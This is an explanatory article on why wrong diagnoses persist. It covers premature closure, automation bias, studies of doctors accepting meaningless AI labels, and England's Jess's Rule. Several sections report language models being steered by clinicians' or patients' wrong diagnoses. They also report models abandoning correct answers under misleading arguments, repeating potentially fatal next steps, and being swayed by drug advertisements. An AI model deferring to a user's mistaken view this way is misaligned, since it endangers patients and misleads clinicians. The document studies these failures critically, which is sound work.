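Models are much weaker at gathering the facts for a diagnosis than at making one from complete information. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 181 cases that it could diagnose from complete information, but made it request the facts one at a time. It was right in 33.1% of cases after three requests and 52.5% after twelve. When it could see the whole case and choose the three most useful facts, those facts were enough for a correct diagnosis in 73.5% of cases. A quarter of its requests were for information it already had. In nearly two thirds of cases,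 its first six requests did not uncover the fact that it later ranked as most useful.

Models are also unreliable at revising their answers. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), models received more clinical data over three rounds, but 65.6% of the diagnoses that began as wrong or only partly right were still not fully right at the end. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) used intensive-care records to isolate one possible cause. They held a patient's current data fixed and changed only the earlier estimate of the risk of needing a ventilator. Raising that estimate from 10% to 90% raised the model's new estimate by 26 percentage points. The main model was small, with 8 billion parameters. Frontier models may be steadier, but larger models in the study were not consistently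 less affected by their own earlier assessments.

Even a model without these weaknesses would deserve less deference at the second visit. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that its first diagnosis is right for 900 of 1,000 patients. Patients come back if their symptoms last longer than expected, which happens to 20% of those it diagnosed correctly and 80% of those it misdiagnosed. Then 180 correctly diagnosed patients and 80 misdiagnosed ones return, and the original diagnosis is right for only 69% of them. In the earlier example, always accepting the AI's answer was the best policy only if that answer was right more than 82% of the time.

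## Why does an accepted diagnosis survive symptoms that do not fit it?

When a patient returns still ill, the doctor has a reason to doubt the first diagnosis but often keeps it. Most of the causes predate AI and lie in how people think and how clinics run. Language models add another because they tend to include a diagnosis already in the conversation in their next answer.

### Why people stop looking

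Premature closure changes what a doctor asks. Once a doctor settles on migraine as the cause of a patient's headaches, the next appointment is about triggers and tablets, not other possible causes. The doctor may never ask whether the patient vomits in the mornings, which can be a sign of raised pressure in the skull. According to AHRQ, a plausible suggestion from an AI can also have this effect by making clinicians less likely to consider rarer alternatives. The agency adds that clinicians may check an AI's output less carefully when it matches what they already suspected.

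If the patient does mention the vomiting, the doctor can explain that as well, because migraine often causes vomiting. Each explanation may be reasonable by itself, but needing four in a month makes the diagnosis doubtful, and a doctor who deals with the complaints one at a time may not notice. Scott Winters's lawyers say that even his worsening condition was explained as a stage of recovery.

Doubting a diagnosis is also more work than keeping it. Instead of writing one line and calling the next patient, a doctor who doubts it has to take the history again, repeat the examination, order tests, and tell the patient that last month's explanation may be wrong. A developer of BODHI, a framework for making medical AI express uncertainty, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that when a fluent system makes a reasonable-sounding recommendation, "the cognitive cost of disagreeing with it is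 considerable". He thought this was especially true on a busy shift, and AHRQ likewise links automation bias to time pressure and heavy workloads. The habit of skipping the check is hard to break because doing so usually doesn't harm the patient.

Diagnostic momentum then makes the diagnosis look better supported than it is. A doctor who finds "migraine" in several records may take them as agreement, when they all repeat one guess that nobody has since tested. A label in the record can mislead a model in the same way. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes*, a study of the model's mistakes on exam questions, describes a question in which a patient with known epilepsy collapses. The ECG shows complete heart block, a failure of the heart's electrical signal that can cause fainting, but the model anchors on the history and answers "seizure". Doctors do sometimes question a label,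 as the hospital doctors who doubted Winters's dysautonomia did.

Doctors also seldom hear about their mistakes. Suppose a GP gives 100 patients the same reassuring diagnosis and is wrong about ten of them. Three of the ten come back, and the other seven go to an emergency department, try another doctor or get better anyway. Unless somebody tells the GP what happened to those seven, the diagnosis will seem to have been right 97% of the time instead of 90%.

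### 223 doctors and a meaningless label

Better feedback might not stop doctors from holding on to a wrong diagnosis. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave doctors immediate feedback on every patient, but most still failed to discover that an AI's classification was wrong. Their two experiments concerned a choice of treatment, not a diagnosis, but they show how doctors can keep accepting a classification despite evidence against it.

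In the first experiment, 105 doctors each treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive. For each patient, the doctor saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

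The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100, where the correct answer was 50 for both. Their average rating was 69.5 for the highly sensitive group and 51 for the others.

The doctors' treatment choices helped make the label look correct. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, against about 48% of the others, only because more of them received the drug. A doctor who compared only the two recovery rates would conclude that the AI was right. To find the error, a doctor had to compare treated patients across the two groups, and then untreated patients. But the average doctor left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to learn much from.

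Another 118 doctors took part in the second experiment, where that excuse did not apply. Their drug had no effect, so about 70% of both the highly sensitive patients and the others recovered whether or not they received it. The doctors still gave it to 78% of the highly sensitive patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 for the two groups, when the correct answer was zero for both.

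Vinas and colleagues attribute the second mistake to an illusion of causality, in which a treatment seems to work because most patients get it and most patients recover. Many real illnesses also go away by themselves, so a wrong diagnosis followed by a useless remedy will often look like a success. Evidence is also selective in diagnosis, as it was in the first experiment, because a doctor who has accepted a diagnosis orders the tests that monitor it and not the one that would reveal another disease.

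Vinas and colleagues used artificial tasks. They recruited self-described doctors online and gave them no medical history, examination or laboratory results to weigh against the label. The experiments also do not show that a label is more persuasive when it comes from an AI, since no group received the same labels from a human expert. The same team had earlier found a similar pattern in members of the public, using labels that the instructions did not explicitly attribute to AI. In the first of the new experiments, the doctors' attitudes to AI did not significantly affect how they used the drug. That fits the earlier finding that residents and nurses sometimes followed recommendations they distrusted.

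### How a diagnosis in the conversation steers a model

Early evidence cast doubt on whether a model would be good at questioning an old diagnosis, even though it doesn't get tired or embarrassed. *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) reports on an experiment by Jonathan Wang and Donald Redelmeier, who wrote two versions of each of ten short cases. Both versions contained the same facts, but one used wording or an order meant to trigger a known bias. GPT-4 showed bias in nine of the ten cases.

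One pair of cases comes close to the problem of an accepted diagnosis. GPT-4 listed pulmonary embolism as a possibility every time when the description began with the patient coughing up blood, but only 26% of the time when it began with the patient's history of chronic lung disease. When interpreting a screening test, GPT-4 almost never ignored how common a disease was, which is better than doctors usually do. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the result is mainly of historical interest.

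A patient's own theory can have a similar effect. Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, simulated consultations in which the patient believed in a wrong diagnosis. The share of the models' errors that matched the patient's belief ranged from 46.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 81.0% for ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo, compared with about a third if the errors had been random. Accuracy fell by 39 percentage points for ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo and by between seven and nine points for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

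The most detailed evidence concerns doctors who share their thinking with a model. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) used 61 hospital cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each cut off before the doctors' discussion. It tested eight models in 21 variants, many of which differed only in how much the model could reason before answering.

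Each variant produced a differential diagnosis and a list of next steps, 20 times under each of three conditions. In the first, it received only the case. In the second, it also received an expert's list of possible diagnoses, which included the right one, and sensible next steps. In the third, it received the case and the same list without the right diagnosis, along with next steps that an inexperienced doctor might propose. Whenever the model received a clinician's list, it was instructed to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

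When the clinician's list omitted the right diagnosis, the models were on average 5.4 percentage points less likely to include it in their own. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, while the two Gemini 3 Pro variants hardly changed (−0.7 and +0.2). The drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 variants.

The models included the right diagnosis more often when they were given the expert's complete list, by 20.4 points on average. This gain was much larger than the loss, but it is less useful because it came in cases where the clinician already had the answer, while the loss came in cases where the clinician needed help. Lopez and colleagues also could not tell whether the models were reasoning better or just copying.

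Lopez and colleagues call this influence "content steering", which means that a model incorporates a diagnosis or plan it has been shown into what looks like its own independent analysis. The models' answers shared three or more diagnoses with the expert's list in 65.8% of runs without the list and 93.5% of runs with it. Each answer could include only three to seven diagnoses, so the borrowed ones may have left no room for the right one.

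Content steering, in which the doctor's notes influence what the model lists, is hard to notice because nothing in the answer marks it. A doctor can recognise flattery when a model replies that the doctor is right, but a steered answer is a ranked list presented as a fresh analysis. To find out which items the model would have produced alone, the doctor would have to run the case again without the notes.

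The models also repeated dangerous plans. Clinicians rated how much harm each step the inexperienced doctor proposed could do. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal steps in at least one of its 20 runs, compared with 11.1% for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting.

Lopez and colleagues deleted the right diagnosis and worsened the next steps at the same time, so either change could have contributed to the average fall of 5.4 points. Some models may also have seen the published cases during training, which would have helped them keep the right answer and made the effect look smaller. The companies have since released newer models, and given the spread between GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro, no single figure can be assumed to apply to them.

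### Models that give way and models that dig in

In a further test, a simulated clinician argued with the model about its diagnosis. The clinician argued for the right diagnosis if the model had chosen wrongly, and for a plausible wrong one if it had chosen correctly. The table combines these results with the effect of the incomplete list.

| Model | Change when the clinician's list omitted the right diagnosis (points) | Wrong choice corrected after a sound argument | Right choice abandoned after a misleading argument |
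|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −29.8 | 100% | 97.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −17.2 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | −11.7 | 93.5% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | −3.9 | 11.9% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | −10.4 | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | −1.7 to −4.4 | 26.3–27.5% | 5.6–7.3% |

GPT-4o changed its answer in response to almost any argument, right or wrong. GPT-5 with reasoning kept its answer in most cases, including nearly three quarters of those where the answer was wrong, even though the test used only cases in which the model's own list already contained the right diagnosis. More reasoning therefore made GPT-5 less likely to adopt a doctor's mistake, but also less likely to correct its own.

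Whether the clinician gave reasons for a wrong diagnosis also affected how often models abandoned a correct one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 42.9% of the time when the clinician gave reasons and 73.9% of the time when the clinician only asserted the wrong diagnosis. GPT-5, run without reasoning, showed the opposite pattern, at 45.7% when the clinician gave reasons and 16.5% when the clinician did not. A diagnosis in a medical record is often stated without reasons, so some models may be influenced more by it than by a reasoned case for the same diagnosis.

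None of these arguments included a new symptom. A patient who returns with a swollen leg provides new evidence, which might shift GPT-5's answer more than an argument about facts it already had.

### Is a second answer a second opinion?

A patient or doctor who asks the same model again, with the old diagnosis still in the conversation, should not treat its agreement as independent confirmation. Suppose that a diagnosis has a 70% chance of being right. Another doctor, who has not heard it, would reach the same diagnosis 80% of the time if it is right and 20% of the time if it is wrong. If that doctor agrees, the chance that the diagnosis is right rises to

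0.7 × 0.8 / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 90%.

Now suppose that a model has the diagnosis in front of it, and agrees 95% of the time if it is right and 85% of the time if it is wrong. Its agreement raises the chance only to

0.7 × 0.95 / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.85) ≈ 72%.

These numbers are invented, but agreement is weak evidence whenever the source would probably have agreed anyway. Asking five more times in the same conversation adds very little, because each reply also draws on the earlier ones. Disagreement would be more informative. If the same model rejected the diagnosis, the chance that the diagnosis is right would drop from 70% to about 44%.

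A chatbot's saved memory could have the same effect as an old diagnosis in the conversation, since it gives the model text from past chats. Lopez and colleagues did not test memory, so this is an inference, but other experiments are consistent with it. In Zeng and Zhang's work with intensive-care records, changing only an earlier risk estimate shifted the model's new one. Text from sources other than the user can also influence a model. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a test of 12 models on 33 physician-written cases, in which a clearly labelled advertisement raised the share of responses choosing the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%.

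Starting a new conversation, with memory off and no mention of the old diagnosis, comes closer to a second opinion. But the same model may miss the disease again for the same reason it did the first time. A patient who has believed in a diagnosis for a month may also describe the symptoms that fit it and leave out the one that doesn't.

*Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* (Seugling, 2026) summarises a paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine* as arguing that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's add to each other instead of cancelling out. GPT-4o's results support this, because the model became much more likely to miss the diagnosis when the clinician had missed it too. A doctor who gets the same incomplete list back from the model may feel more certain, although Lopez and colleagues did not measure how the models' answers affected doctors.

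But a doctor's errors and a model's need not compound each other. Gemini 3 Pro performed almost as well when the clinician's list was incomplete, and pooling answers from physicians and LLMs has produced better results than using either alone. Their errors are more likely to cancel out if each reaches an answer before seeing the other's. Lopez and colleagues therefore advise doctors who use an easily steered model to get its differential diagnosis before giving it their own.

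### Ways to reduce the steering

Sometimes the model cannot answer first because the doctor's opinion is already in the record. Lopez and colleagues tested whether admitting doubt would help, using GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They added a statement beginning "I am not confident in my reasoning" to the clinician's notes, told the model that the user was an inexperienced clinician, or did both.

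With the statement of doubt, the models listed the right diagnosis about as often as they did when working alone, and they still benefited as much from an expert's good list. The statement did less to move the right diagnosis to the top of the list, which matters because a busy doctor may not read as far as the fifth item. For GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, none of the three prompts made much difference to how often the right diagnosis came first.

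The prompts also reduced the share of harmful next steps that the models repeated in more than half of the 20 runs. For steps that could cause moderate harm, the share fell from 24.2% to 1.2%, but for potentially fatal steps it fell only slightly, from 3.7% to 2.9%. GPT-5 repeated 40.7% of the potentially fatal steps at least once without the prompts and 37.0% to 51.9% with them, so one of the prompts made it repeat more of these steps.

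Another remedy was to run each case 20 times and keep only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the answers. Averaged over all 21 variants, this cut the share of potentially fatal steps that the models repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%, but it also discarded about a fifth of the expert's helpful steps. The filter removes advice that a model gives only occasionally, but it cannot remove a mistake that the model makes nearly every time. GPT-4o still repeated 29.6% of the potentially fatal steps after filtering. Lopez and colleagues applied the filter to next steps, not diagnoses, so it is unclear how well it would catch a wrong diagnosis.

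Zuo and colleagues found less benefit from changing the prompt, which gave their models only limited protection against a patient's wrong belief. They tested older models, which may explain part of the difference. A system that separated the conversation with the patient from the diagnostic reasoning did better. A statement of doubt also helps only if somebody thinks to add it, and a person who has fully accepted a diagnosis has no reason to.

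## When should persistent symptoms reopen a diagnosis?

Clinicians usually need an outside prompt to question an accepted diagnosis, often a symptom that has lasted longer than the diagnosed illness normally would. The more often harmless illnesses also last that long, the less doubt the symptom should raise.

### What four weeks of symptoms add

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. In an example with invented numbers, 20,000 people ask an AI about the same symptom, and 1,000 of them (5%) have a serious disease. The AI answers "benign" to 95% of the people with a benign illness and 30% of those with the serious disease. It therefore reassures 18,050 people correctly and 300 incorrectly. Someone who has just been reassured has a 1.6% chance of serious disease (300 out of 18,350).

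Now suppose symptoms last more than four weeks in 10% of benign cases and 95% of serious ones. Of the people the AI reassured, 1,805 with a benign illness and 285 with the serious disease are still unwell after four weeks. The chance of serious disease among them is 285 out of 2,090, or 13.6%.

The same calculation is shorter in odds. The odds of serious disease start at 1 to 19, and each piece of evidence multiplies them by its likelihood ratio, which is how often it occurs in serious cases divided by how often it occurs in benign ones:

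(1/19) × (0.30/0.95) × (0.95/0.10) ≈ 0.158, or a probability of 13.6%.

The AI's reassurance divides the odds of serious disease by about three, but persistent symptoms multiply them by 9.5, so persistence is the stronger evidence. The reassurance still lowers the chance of serious disease after four weeks, which would be 33% without it.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that, among people with the serious disease, those the AI reassured are as likely to have lasting symptoms as those it warned, and that the same holds among people with a benign illness. This may be false. The AI might mostly miss serious cases with mild symptoms that come and go. If only 60% of the missed cases had symptoms that lasted past four weeks, the final risk would be 9.1% instead of 13.6%. The risk could also be higher than 13.6% if the AI is particularly good at recognising illnesses that pass quickly, because fewer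 of the benign cases it reassured would still have symptoms at four weeks.

### How high is 13.6%?

If the serious disease were cancer, 13.6% would be well above the risk at which English guidance generally calls for an urgent referral. NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, writes clinical guidelines for the NHS and based most of its urgent cancer recommendations on a risk of 3%. Its earlier guidance had used a mixture of risk levels, few of them below 5%. The committee that revised it chose 3% to find more cancers, after weighing that benefit against the expense and clinical downsides of investigating more people. NICE's *Appendix B stakeholder consultation comments table* describes the figure as a consensus and the approach as pragmatic, so 3% should not be read as a calculated optimum.

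At a risk of 3%, doctors investigate about 32 people without cancer for every person who has it. Among the people with lasting symptoms in the example, they would investigate about six people without serious disease for every one with it. The conclusion also holds even if the independence assumption is quite inaccurate, because the share of missed serious cases with lasting symptoms would have to fall from 95% to below 19% before the final risk dropped under 3%.

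The final risk depends much more on the starting risk. If 0.5% of the people asking had the serious disease instead of 5%, the risk after the AI's reassurance and four weeks of symptoms would be only 1.5%. Young adults with possible cancer symptoms are often in this position. Persistent symptoms raise their odds by the same factor, but their starting risk is so low that they still don't reach the threshold for urgent referral.

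A physical examination or a blood test is worth doing at a lower risk of disease than a specialist investigation because it costs far less. NICE did not apply the 3% threshold to tests that GPs can routinely order themselves, such as blood tests and chest X-rays. For children and young people, it also made recommendations below the 3% threshold, but did not set a specific figure.

### Jess's Rule

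Jess's Rule, which the NHS launched in England on 23 September 2025, asks GPs to think again at a patient's third visit. It is named after Jessica Brady, who died of cancer in December 2020, aged 27. According to NHS England, she had 20 consultations with her GP practice in the last five months of her life, and none led to the diagnosis. After she paid for a private referral, doctors found a stage-four adenocarcinoma, a cancer that starts in gland tissue, three weeks before she died.

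*GPs encouraged to take 'three strikes and rethink approach'*, an article in the GP magazine Pulse, describes a woman with a persistent cough and other symptoms whose doctors told her that she probably had Long Covid. The diagnosis was plausible, but her symptoms continued and she had no physical examination because the pandemic prevented her from seeing a doctor in person. This happened two years before ChatGPT became available.

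The rule applies when a patient comes to the practice for the third time with the same symptom or concern. NHS England's *Letter* (2025) to local medical directors says that re-evaluation may be appropriate if the condition has unexpectedly not resolved, the symptoms are escalating, or there is no substantiated diagnosis. The GP should then "reflect, review and rethink".

Reflecting means going back over what the patient has said and considering what has changed or what the practice missed. If the earlier consultations were remote, the GP should now physically examine the patient in person. At the review stage, a GP who is uncertain should consider asking a colleague for a second opinion, and should check for red flags whatever the patient's age or background. Rethinking means referring the patient for further tests or to a specialist, if appropriate. The UK government's launch announcement,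 *Jessica Brady's legacy inspires new life-saving GP safety rule* (2025), also encourages GPs to go through the patient's records thoroughly.

Rereading the records can also add to diagnostic momentum. A GP who takes a new history before reading the old notes may be less likely to hear only what fits those notes.

The rule does not require a referral at the third visit. It is not a law and needs no extra training, and an opinion article in Pulse points out that it "has no teeth" because it is not part of GPs' contract. In January 2026 the government sent posters about the rule to all 6,170 practices in England, but practices do not have to put them up, according to Pulse's *GP practices asked to display posters promoting ‘three strikes and rethink’ approach*.

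### What GPs think of it

The Royal College of General Practitioners supports Jess's Rule. In the college's *College responds to launch of Jess’s Rule* (2025), then-chair Kamila Hawthorne called it best practice to review a diagnosis when treatment does not seem to be working or the patient is deteriorating. She added that the early symptoms of many cancers resemble those of more common and less serious conditions.

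Many of the GPs who commented on Pulse's launch article said they had worked this way for decades. One recalled that when he began training in 1990, the advice was to refer at the second contact. If the principle was that widely taught, Jessica Brady's doctors may well have known it too, and a reminder might not have changed what happened.

Others feared the rule would do harm. One GP, Matt Barton, predicted more investigations, more demand from worried healthy people, and longer waits for the few with a rare disease. Another, Dylan Summers, argued that the rule was either a platitude or an instruction to rely less on clinical intuition and more on tests. An instruction of that kind, he wrote, needed a full assessment of risks and benefits, because lowering the threshold for low-risk patients makes it harder for high-risk patients to be seen. *Jess’s Rule will ‘take away GPs’ autonomy’* (Tanner,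 2025) reports similar fears about an overstretched system. Comments under an article come from whoever chooses to write them, so they show what the objections are but not how many GPs share them.

GPs had the same worry about vague symptoms in general. In the interview study *GP referral to rapid diagnostic centres for non-specific cancer symptoms*, they described keeping cancer in mind at every consultation while knowing that "you don't want to refer everyone", because doing so could overwhelm cancer services.

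Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of whether the rule leads to earlier diagnoses. The UK government's announcement of the posters, *Life-saving Jess’s Rule to be advertised in every GP surgery*, describes an encouraging response from GPs but gives no data on patients. Evaluating the rule will be difficult because it started everywhere in England on the same day, leaving no English practices without it for comparison, and many GPs were already following the practice it recommends. Scotland might provide a comparison group. Work is under way there on whether the rule is relevant and feasible, according to *Jess's Rule in Primary Care*, a page from NES, the Scottish health service's training body.

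### Are repeat visits a sign of serious disease?

People with undiagnosed cancer see their GPs more often. *Primary Care Use before Cancer Diagnosis in Adolescents and Young Adults* compared young people who developed cancer with others who did not. The two groups had very similar numbers of consultations until eight months before diagnosis, when the numbers began to diverge. In the final three months, young women with cancer had twice as many consultations as the comparison group, and young men 3.7 times as many. The rise began 17 months before diagnosis for tumours of the brain and nervous system, but only three months before for melanoma.

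*Morbidity and measures of the diagnostic process in primary care* found that 25% of 11,473 people diagnosed with cancer in England in 2014 had three or more consultations before their GP referred them. The government's launch announcement cites a report by the Nuffield Trust and the Health Foundation, two health research charities, in which half of patients aged 16 to 24 needed at least three interactions with their practice before a cancer diagnosis, compared with one in five patients overall.

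*Emergency diagnosis of cancer and previous general practice consultations* cites average intervals between first consultation and referral of 34 days for patients with three consultations, 47 days for those with four, and 97 days for those with five or more. Acting at the third visit would not necessarily have saved the last group two months, because these patients probably had vaguer symptoms to begin with, and a GP who rethought the diagnosis then might still not have suspected cancer. A return visit also isn't always evidence about the diagnosis, since patients often come back just to discuss a test result.

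All these studies start from people with cancer and look back, but a GP seeing a patient for the third time needs to know how many such patients have cancer. *Features of childhood cancer in primary care* reports that, among children who had seen a GP in a three-month period, 35.5% of those about to be diagnosed with cancer had made four or more visits, compared with 9.1% of the others. This gives a likelihood ratio of 3.9. Yet childhood cancer is so rare that the risk after four or more visits was only 0.13 per 1,000, or about one in 7,700. The study counted visits for any reason, so four visits for the same unexplained symptom would presumably mean a higher risk, but hardly one near 3%.

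The risks are higher for adults, though many are still below the threshold. *Cancer risk in patients with four non-specific symptoms* (Williamson, Behal and colleagues, 2026) reports that over half of people diagnosed with cancer first present with symptoms that can have many causes, such as fatigue, weight loss or abdominal pain. Among people aged 30 and over who see a GP about fatigue for the first time, the risk of cancer is 2.6% for men and 1.4% for women. It passes 3% in men from age 65 and in women from age 80.

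Part of that risk is unrelated to the fatigue. Compared with people who did not report it, the extra risk was 1.5 percentage points for men and 0.5 for women, so most of the women's risk would have been there anyway. Williamson and colleagues warn that this high background risk in older people can lead to over-testing. A scan may find a cancer that did not cause the symptom. That is sometimes lucky for the patient, but doctors could use the same reasoning to justify scanning people with no symptoms.

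England has referral routes for patients with non-specific symptoms. Evaluations have found cancer in a similar share of these patients as of those referred for a particular cancer, and have also found other serious diseases. According to Williamson and colleagues, nobody has studied how many times these patients saw a GP before their referral, or compared the routes with a control group. The risks that Williamson and colleagues report are also mostly for a symptom's first appearance in the record. A GP would need the risks for a symptom that has already lasted a month to replace the invented numbers in the Bayesian example.

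### Four reasons to think again

The safety-netting advice in NICE's *Suspected cancer* (2015, last updated in April 2026) depends on what happens to the symptoms rather than on the number of visits, which is a crude sign that something is wrong. If a patient's symptom carries some risk of cancer but the patient does not meet the criteria for referral, the GP should consider a review, either at an agreed time or if the patient develops new symptoms, remains concerned, or finds that the symptoms recur, persist or worsen. This is a committee's recommendation and does not show how much delay such advice prevents. The committee still relied on this advice in 2026, when it recommended urgent action for unexplained weight loss in people aged 60 and over and was reassured that safety-netting would allow for reviews of younger adults.

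Four kinds of change are worth separating, because each is evidence of a different sort and calls for a different question.

**The symptoms do not resolve in the expected time.** NICE defines a persistent symptom as one that continues beyond the period normally associated with problems that get better by themselves. The clinician judges the exact period, which depends on the symptom and its severity. This trigger works only if someone has said how long the illness should last. For example, a patient needs to be told "it's a virus, and the cough should be gone in three weeks" rather than just "it's a virus." There may be no such date for a long-term condition such as migraine or irritable bowel syndrome, and there was none for Winters's alleged "healing arc."

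A symptom can become less worrying the longer it lasts. Williamson and colleagues report that people with unexplained weight loss are most likely to be diagnosed with cancer in the first six months after a GP records the weight loss. A headache that has stayed the same for ten years is usually less worrying than one that began six weeks ago, because a growing tumour would probably have caused other problems by then.

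**The symptoms get worse.** A patient who is deteriorating should not wait until the expected recovery date to be reassessed. Some harmless illnesses get worse before they improve, so the clinician should consider whether this one would normally still be getting worse. A cold may get worse on the second day, but one that is worse in the third week needs another explanation. What the patient can no longer do also matters, and a note that reads only "still dizzy" would omit it.

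**A new symptom appears.** In September 2014 a man who had recently arrived from Liberia went to an emergency department in Texas with fever, headache and abdominal pain. Staff thought he had sinusitis and discharged him. Three days later he returned by ambulance with diarrhoea as well, and two days after that he tested positive for Ebola, according to BJGP Life's *Why GPs need to be able to recognise high-consequence infectious diseases* (2026). He died, and two nurses who cared for him caught the virus but survived.

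Sinusitis does not normally cause diarrhoea, but a doctor determined to keep the diagnosis could have blamed a stomach bug or a side effect of a medicine. A better test is whether the doctor would have predicted the symptom from the diagnosis. If not, the diagnosis has become less likely, even if the doctor can find another explanation for the symptom.

**The treatment does not work.** NICE tells GPs to consider an endoscopy, a camera examination of the gullet and stomach, for people aged 55 or over whose indigestion persists despite treatment. *Jess's Rule*, by the law firm Kennedys, also lists a failing treatment plan as a reason to rethink a diagnosis. The first things to check are whether the dose is wrong and whether the patient has taken the medicine, since the diagnosis may still be right. A treatment that works can also mislead doctors, as it did in the second experiment by Vinas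 and colleagues. For example, a painkiller can relieve pain caused by a tumour.

A reassuring test can lead a doctor to overlook all four triggers. *Identifying opportunities for shared decision-making through patients’ and physicians’ perceptions*, a study of malpractice claims against GPs, describes a patient with chronic back pain who was reassured after a normal X-ray and later found to have cancer that had spread. Patients in such cases complained that the GP had held on to the first diagnosis too long, and said their persistent symptoms were a reason to reassess it. The GPs replied that the tests had been reassuring or that treatment had seemed to help. Malpractice claims include only cases that went wrong, so they cannot show how often a GP in that position is right to wait.

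The Bayesian example applies to a normal test result as well as to an AI's reassurance. NICE reminds doctors that chest X-rays can miss cancer. It also now advises against relying on a particular blood test alone for women under 40 with symptoms of ovarian cancer, partly because of the risk of false reassurance. If their symptoms persist, the GP should consider an ultrasound scan. If the scan is normal, the GP should look for other causes and tell the patient when to return.

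### Why red flags should not wait for a third visit

Persistence matters most when each symptom is weak evidence by itself. A red-flag symptom is already strong evidence, so waiting to see whether it continues delays diagnosis and adds little information. NICE recommends an urgent cancer referral for anyone with dysphagia (difficulty swallowing) and for anyone aged 40 or over with an unexplained cough that brings up blood. Neither recommendation requires a previous visit. The patient should have cancer diagnosed or ruled out within 28 days of referral.

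The average patient who had three consultations before a cancer referral was referred 34 days after the first. That delay may be acceptable for a tired 30-year-old with a normal examination, but not for someone who can't swallow. A stroke, a pulmonary embolism or meningitis may leave no time for a second visit. Jess's Rule is not an instruction to delay action until the third consultation, and a GP who read it as permission to wait would be misusing it.

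Jessica Brady's case may have involved missed red flags. Matthew Woodhouse, another GP commenting in Pulse, cited BBC reports that she had lost a lot of weight and had night sweats, a persistent cough and very enlarged lymph nodes. He argued that these clearly suggested cancer and that more flexible referral routes would help such patients more than another rule. NICE tells GPs to consider an urgent referral for adults with unexplained enlarged lymph nodes, taking night sweats and weight loss into account. But as Woodhouse acknowledged, it is unclear from the reports when each symptom developed, and her doctors have not given their version. Lymph nodes are also hard to assess by telephone, which is a good reason for the rule to call for a face-to-face examination.

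NICE advises GPs to consider referring a child when a parent's concern persists, even if the symptoms most likely have a harmless cause. Figures on childhood cancer help explain this advice, since GPs would almost never refer a child if they waited until the number of visits indicated a 3% risk.

### The weeks a practice does not see

The health minister Stephen Kinnock told Parliament in March 2026 that Jess's Rule applies when a patient "has attended general practice three or more times" (Parallel Parliament, *Diagnosis*, 2026). The rule counts contacts with a GP practice, so if someone discusses a symptom with a chatbot every day for five weeks and then sees a GP, that visit counts as the first.

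On the invented numbers above, a patient who comes in after four weeks of symptoms and a chatbot's reassurance has a 13.6% chance of serious disease. But the practice may see a new complaint, for which it is sensible to wait. If the GP then applies the rule by waiting for two more visits, they start counting when the count should already be complete. Software that searches medical records for return visits also misses the earlier chatbot conversations, because they are not in the record.

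The chatbot's diagnosis may also influence the GP. *Attributing non-specific symptoms to cancer in general practice*, a review that found only eight relevant studies, lists patients attributing their symptoms to another illness among the factors that may affect whether a GP suspects cancer. The review was not about chatbots, but a patient who says "it's my dysautonomia again" gives the GP an explanation along with the symptom.

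NICE's definitions make this mistake less likely than a count of visits does. A symptom is "unexplained" if a healthcare professional has not reached a diagnosis after taking a history, examining the patient and doing any initial tests. A symptom diagnosed only by a chatbot is therefore still unexplained, and the patient still qualifies for any referral that depends on an unexplained symptom. The patient may lose this protection if the GP accepts the chatbot's diagnosis and writes it in the notes, because the symptom then appears to have a medical explanation.

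One could extend Jess's Rule so that consultations with a chatbot count towards the three, though no organisation or prominent doctor appears to have proposed this. When asked to extend the rule to emergency departments and child assessment units, Kinnock replied that it is designed for GPs. Even within a practice, it can be unclear which visits count. Gerard Bulger, a GP commenting in Pulse, asked what counts as a GP consultation when patients are often sent to a pharmacist or another member of staff instead.

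Counting chatbot conversations would be harder still. An anxious person can have three in one evening about a pain that began at lunchtime, and their number is almost no help in predicting whether the pain will last. The GP would do better to count time from the day the symptom began, and to ask what the patient has already tried and who or what suggested the diagnosis. That takes a minute and needs no new rule, but it works only for patients who reach a GP. For those who stay at home, the chatbot would have to detect that the symptoms have gone on too long.

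## Which ways of presenting AI advice help clinicians catch its errors?

Doctors need to check AI advice most closely when it is most likely to be wrong. Researchers call this trust calibration, and telling doctors to be careful does not seem to be enough to achieve it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* found that wrong AI advice misled doctors even after they had taken a course on evaluating it. Researchers have therefore tried changing what doctors see on the screen and when they see it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of AI's risks and possible safeguards, lists two general approaches: giving users accurate expectations of how well a system performs, and counteracting mental shortcuts such as anchoring on the first suggestion.

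Presenting AI advice in a way that makes doctors more suspicious may not help patients if the doctors then reject more of the right advice as well as more of the wrong advice.

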